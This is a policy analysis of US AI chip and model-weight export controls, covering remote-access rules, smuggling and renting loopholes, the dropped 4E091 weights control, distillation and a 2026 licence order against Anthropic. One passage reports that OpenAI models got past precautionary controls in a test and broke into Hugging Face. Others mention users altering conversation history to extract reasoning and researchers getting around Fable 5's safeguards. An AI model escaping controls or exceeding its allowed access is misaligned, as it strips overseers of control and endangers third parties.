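BIS extended the control to indirect access to deal with middlemen. If a Singaporean company rents 2,000 H100s to train a model for a company in Beijing, the data centre has to treat the Beijing company as the customer. The ownership check is broader than the licence requirement. National Law Review reports that exporters should find out whether a data centre's customers are directly or indirectly owned or controlled by people from restricted countries, while the licence requirement depends on the location of the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent. A Chinese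 investor's minority stake in a Malaysian startup would come up in the check but might not trigger the requirement.

The exemption for American companies offers another way to evade the controls. An American firm like Alan Hsu's, in the Texas smuggling case, could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia and import chips there without a licence. It would have to appear in monthly reports, which investigators could check, but the reports would be reliable only if the people supplying the information were honest.

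### Why lawyers disagree about its breadth

Holland & Knight describes the new rule as replacing a worldwide licence requirement with "more targeted controls", while an article in Legal 500 calls it "AI Diffusion 2.0". Both descriptions can be fair.

| Transaction | Diffusion Rule | Remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|
| A Polish company buys 10,000 H100s for Polish customers | Licence, within Poland's limit, or approved status | No licence |
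| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 H100s for local hospitals | No licence, as a small order | Licence |
| An American company sends 10,000 H100s to its own data centre in Malaysia for local customers | Licence or approved status | No licence, but monthly reports |
| A German company buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese firm | No licence if the firm could not train a frontier model on them | Licence |

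The Polish buyer would consider the new rule much narrower, but the German buyer has lost an exemption and must now investigate its customers and their customers. The licence under the Diffusion Rule depended mainly on where the chips were going and how many there were, while the data-centre control depends on who uses them and applies in all 18 favoured allies.

BIS also made it harder for chip designers in some countries to have their products made without its approval. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for designers in Israel, who cannot use the easier "authorised" route. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calls the package the most significant expansion of advanced-computing controls under the Trump administration so far. It can still be narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which the administration never applied.

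The new control spares most honest buyers from applying for anything, but it makes evasion hard to prevent because the fact that triggers it is one of the hardest to verify. A shipping document lists the chips' destination but not who will rent them next year. A data centre can change customers in an afternoon, and the exporter has to rely on what the operator reports. The location checks that Avellar and Grunewald recommend would not help much, because the chips would be where the owner said they were. BIS would need customer records, bills or measurements of how the chips were being used.

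The country list avoids this difficulty but requires more innocent buyers to apply for licences. It also lets BIS concentrate its few officers on five places where it already suspects diversion. A sale like the Aivres one would now need a licence under both parts of the rule. The first part would apply because of the client, since 2,300 Blackwell chips at about 36,000 TPP each supply roughly 83 million TPP, seven times the data-centre limit. The second would apply because the buyer was in Indonesia. An Indonesian company that hid its client's identity might avoid the first requirement but would still have to apply under the second.

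### Early responses

The Chinese government said the rule went against the consensus between the two countries' leaders (Moroses, 2026, *Commerce Curbs Chips Access After Nvidia CEO Resigns*). Beijing may try to bargain for the rule's removal, as it did with the Affiliates Rule.

Shortly before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. Electricity use is a helpful check because a data centre that claims to hold 10,000 chips but draws power for only 2,000 would need to explain the difference. The announcement suggests that Malaysia would rather police its own industry than lose access to the chips, although officials have not yet shown how closely they will check the figures.

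John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step". In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he treats renting as a loophole that China had exploited for years. American cloud companies gained an advantage over local rivals in the five listed countries, but they may not keep it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that President Trump has also talked of restricting the data centres that American companies run abroad, without making clear what he intends.

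The American exemption could make foreign cooperation harder to get, if Lisa Martin is right that other governments want the leading country to make sacrifices too. A Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. American firms do give something up, since they too need licences to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. Malaysia's government may still think the security measure favours American business.

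The rule could eventually provide better evidence on whether legal renting reduces smuggling. If Chinese companies have been renting chips instead of buying smuggled ones, the premium over foreign prices should rise as their contracts end, particularly after the 17 February 2027 deadline. Other changes could make the result harder to interpret, including Beijing's treatment of imported H200s and how many existing contracts BIS licenses.

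## Controls on model weights

The January 2025 framework also controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, though BIS abandoned it before anyone had to comply. The case for narrow controls looks different for weights than for chips, because weights are only a file and a rival can gain much of a model's capability without copying that file.

### Entry 4E091

The control, number 4E091 on the American list, applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a new task. At 400 trillion useful operations a second each, a plausible rate for training, 29,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about 100 days. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that BIS did not believe any model met the criteria in January 2025, but expected the most advanced models to do so soon.

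The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted published (or "open") weights, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models built from published ones with limited extra training. In its introduction to the rule, BIS set that limit at 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever was higher, though Mondaq's summary gives 10^25 or 10 percent.

Another exemption covered any closed model less capable than the best published one. BIS reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert such a model when a better one was free. This exemption directly applied the argument for narrow controls, because the list of controlled models would shrink automatically as legal substitutes improved.

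The control was much broader by destination, since it applied to every country. BIS would presumably approve licences for the 18 favoured allies and refuse them for everyone else. Companies based in the United States or those allies could store weights without a licence anywhere outside the restricted countries if they met security conditions. BIS also claimed authority over foreign weights if the developer had trained them on chips subject to American rules.

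BIS also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if a customer from outside the United States and the 18 allies wanted to train a model above the threshold. The company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to take the weights abroad, and BIS warned that the company might be helping to break the law if it didn't ask.

BIS adopted the control because it thought the next generation of models would make it much easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. Someone who has the weights can remove a developer's safeguards more easily than someone who only uses the model online. BIS thought controlling weaker models would be futile, because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It left online access unrestricted so that foreigners could keep using American models without having the weights.

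*BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025) summarises the reasons BIS gave for dropping the framework in May 2025, and none of them was specific to weights. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule removed 4E091, the weights control, along with the rest of the framework. BIS discussed only chips and servers in its announcement. BIS therefore seems to have removed the weights control because the control was in the same framework as the chip quotas, not because officials had found it ineffective.

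### A terabyte takes two hours

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. An ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 2.2 hours. The model also fits on a pocket-sized drive.

A smuggler who brings 100 chips into China supplies only 100 chips' worth of computing power. A single copy of a model's weights, like a single copy of encryption software, is enough to make as many more as a rival wants, and the owner still has the original. Measuring evasion by the share of restricted goods that reaches a rival therefore makes little sense for weights, because the rival gets either none or all of them.

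The risk of losing model weights rises with the number of sites that store them. Suppose each site independently has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year. With five sites, the chance of at least one loss is about 10 percent. With 50 sites, it is 64 percent. Keeping the weights in a few well-guarded buildings while customers everywhere use the model online should therefore be safer than licensing many transfers, and this was roughly what BIS intended.

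A thief still needs chips to run the model. Nvidia's H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so 11 could hold a one-terabyte model. Serving millions of users or training a successor would take far more chips. Chip controls can therefore limit how much a thief does with stolen weights but cannot prevent their use.

### Theft and leaks

A rival can gain a model's capability by at least four routes, and export licences do little about most of them.

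| Route | What the rival gains | Would a licence requirement help? | Other ways to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The whole model | Little, because thieves do not apply for licences | Better security at the developer |
| Leak by someone with permission | The whole model | Somewhat, by limiting foreign recipients | Fewer recipients and better vetting |
| Open publication | The whole model | Only if it covered published weights, which 4E091 did not | Rules on what developers may publish |
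| Distillation | Some of the capability | Only if online access counted as an export | Identity checks and limits on use |

Stealing weights was illegal long before 2025, so 4E091 mainly gave prosecutors another charge. Its security conditions might have protected copies abroad, but not copies in the United States. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States normally counts as an export. That rule could have affected insiders, but BIS exempted foreigners who worked for American or allied companies. The exemption let AI companies keep their foreign researchers and left the companies to vet them.

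*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack a developer and proposed five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. The report is now a historical baseline, because companies have since announced stronger protections, though outsiders have little means of checking these claims. Anthropic, for example, said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems holding its weights. If a company capped outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second, a terabyte would take about nine days to leave, which would give security staff more time to notice a theft.

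A laboratory's security can fail even without a foreign spy. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, writes that in July 2026 OpenAI's models got past precautionary controls during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident suggests that a leading laboratory's security is not always as strong as the laboratory thinks, although it did not involve a rival stealing weights.

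Leaks come from people who obtained the weights legitimately. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. LLaMA was far below the threshold that 4E091 later set. A licence requirement could have reduced the number of foreign recipients, but a single careless or disgruntled American could still have leaked the weights.

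### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers. Companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. American laboratories object when rivals distill their models without permission.

OpenAI claimed in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek training on its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic claimed that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would not look unusual for a busy customer. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) states that Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts again in October 2026.

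These claims come from companies that compete with the firms they accuse. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes a congressional report that gives the claims some support. According to the report, federal investigations found Chinese developers using proxy networks and false accounts to collect answers from American models. But evidence that a company collected answers does not show how much its model improved.

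If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the total would be 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek said it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, about 460 times as many. This rough comparison suggests that a developer using distillation on this scale still has to do most of its own training, and needs the chips for it. But the copied answers may be very valuable in the last stage of training, when a model learns to reason through difficult problems or use software tools.

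Entry 4E091 did not restrict distillation, because distillation does not transfer a model's weights. Laboratories have to prevent it by controlling access. Zhou reports that Anthropic strengthened the separation between its models and stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which had helped them extract the model's reasoning.

Hansen wants Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and the government to put the Chinese laboratories involved on the Entity List. According to Zhou, the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation by mid-October 2026. A listing could deter distillation by making it harder for a laboratory to buy American goods. It would do less to block distillation, since a company that already opens accounts under false names can keep doing so.

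### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

The US government briefly tried controlling access as well as weights. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, whom 4E091 would have exempted.

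Anthropic switched the models off for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Anthropic said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. After the withdrawal, Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 gradually and had clearance to release Mythos 5 to American organisations (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

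Officials normally use such letters to require licences for dealings with particular parties that may be involved in weapons programmes. Just Security, a law and policy journal, called this letter's breadth unprecedented. The legal theory was also uncertain, because using a model online is more like renting computing capacity than receiving a file, and BIS had earlier treated renting capacity as outside the export rules.

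The order covered only one company's models, but it was extremely broad in the buyers it affected. It probably prevented nearly all evasion for about 18 days, because there was no service left to misuse. It also cut off American customers whom the government did not want to restrict. Even a control on few items can block many permitted buyers if the seller cannot tell them from forbidden ones. With more notice, Anthropic might have built identity checks, but people who already use false accounts to distil models would have tried to fool those too.

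### How long would a high threshold stay narrow?

4E091's strength was that few companies could train a model with 10^26 operations. Officials could have identified all of them, visited their data centres and learned how they protected their weights, which is much easier than watching thousands of chip resellers.

But a fixed threshold covers more companies as chips improve. Nvidia's B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's computing power, so 100,000 of them running at the same efficiency would pass 10^26 operations in about 13 days. BIS would have had to keep raising the threshold, as the government did with computers in the 1990s, or let the control become broader.

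Training operations are also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. A standard estimate of training operations multiplies the parameters active for each token by the number of training tokens and by six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters for V3, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. V3 nonetheless rivalled leading American models when DeepSeek published it, weeks before BIS issued the rule. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

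Open models could also have reduced the number of closed models the control covered. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found in *Beyond the Binary* that open models were rapidly closing the gap with closed ones, and Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average. If a gap of that size persisted, a closed model would lose its controlled status about three months after release. The control would then be less useful, but it would also be less necessary, since few spies would try to steal a model if they could soon download a comparable one for free.

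If open models fell further behind closed ones, the control would last longer and protect more. Stolen weights would also be worth more, which is the scarcity argument against narrow controls. A government that relies on this kind of control therefore has to demand very good security from the few companies it covers.

The exemption also meant that an American company might have needed a licence to send a powerful model to a bank in India, but not to publish the same model for the whole world. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the exemption left most open-source development outside the controls and undermined their purpose.

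### Controlling open weights

A broader rule could require a licence before a developer publishes powerful weights. Özcan and colleagues explain the main argument for acting on open models, which is that developers cannot recall published weights and users can remove the built-in safeguards through further training. A model can therefore be denied to a rival only before it is published.

How much a broader rule would deny China depends on who makes the best open models. The congressional report found that Chinese open models had spread widely through the American economy and that no American ones could match them on price and performance. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI. If American open models are behind China's, stopping their publication would deny Chinese developers very little. The rule would matter most if an American company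 published a model well ahead of every foreign one, and a high threshold could cover that case without restricting ordinary open models.

BIS could in theory claim authority over Chinese weights trained on American chips, as it did for closed models in 2025. But it could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing them online. It could only threaten Americans who hosted or used the weights, or cut the developer off from American goods. Administration officials have floated export controls on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press.

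Controls on open weights would burden many people who pose no threat. BIS noted in 2025 that small research groups use open weights to study safety, and that small companies had built many of the best translation tools from them. An article in Just Security argues that licensing would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would destroy the openness that makes these models useful. Licensing would also do little about misuse within the United States. Another Just Security article predicts that governments, universities and startups abroad will turn to Chinese models if American ones disappear. Those customers would be defecting, much as satellite operators did when they turned to European manufacturers.

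Evasion would probably increase as well. A student who sent an American model to a friend abroad might be breaking the law, and anyone with a copy could repost it from a country without such a rule. According to an article in Tech Policy Press, broad controls on models could encourage companies to move their work between jurisdictions, weaken their incentive to comply and make models harder to track. No broad control on weights has operated long enough to test these predictions, but they fit what happened with encryption software.

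Some opponents of open weights make an economic argument instead. The policy writer Dean Ball fears that free models will destroy the profits that pay for frontier research. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that this fear is hard to reconcile with his view that frontier models remain far better and more valuable. If they do, customers should keep paying for them. Both could be partly right, because a better model can still lose customers for whom a cheaper one is good enough.

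The industry has mostly opposed broad restrictions. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against them after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table". Some signatories have an obvious interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run open models.

An American licensing rule could also face free-speech lawsuits, as the encryption controls did. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway. The rulings on source code from the 1990s and 2000 may not apply to weights, because people write and read source code, while weights are billions of numbers that a computer has adjusted.

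Tech Policy Press suggests requiring developers of both open and closed models to reduce foreseeable risks. This duty would apply equally to Americans and foreigners, and would not depend on stopping files at the border. However, it would not keep a safe but powerful model from a rival, so it suits a government worried about misuse better than one trying to preserve a lead in AI.

Since BIS removed 4E091 in November 2026, the main American proposals have not included export controls on weights. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* lists bills on chip tracking, chipmaking equipment, remote access and congressional oversight of chip exports, but none that would require a licence for weights. Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the two committee chairmen behind the congressional report, want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk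 infrastructure. Their plan would still let Chinese developers download whatever American companies publish.
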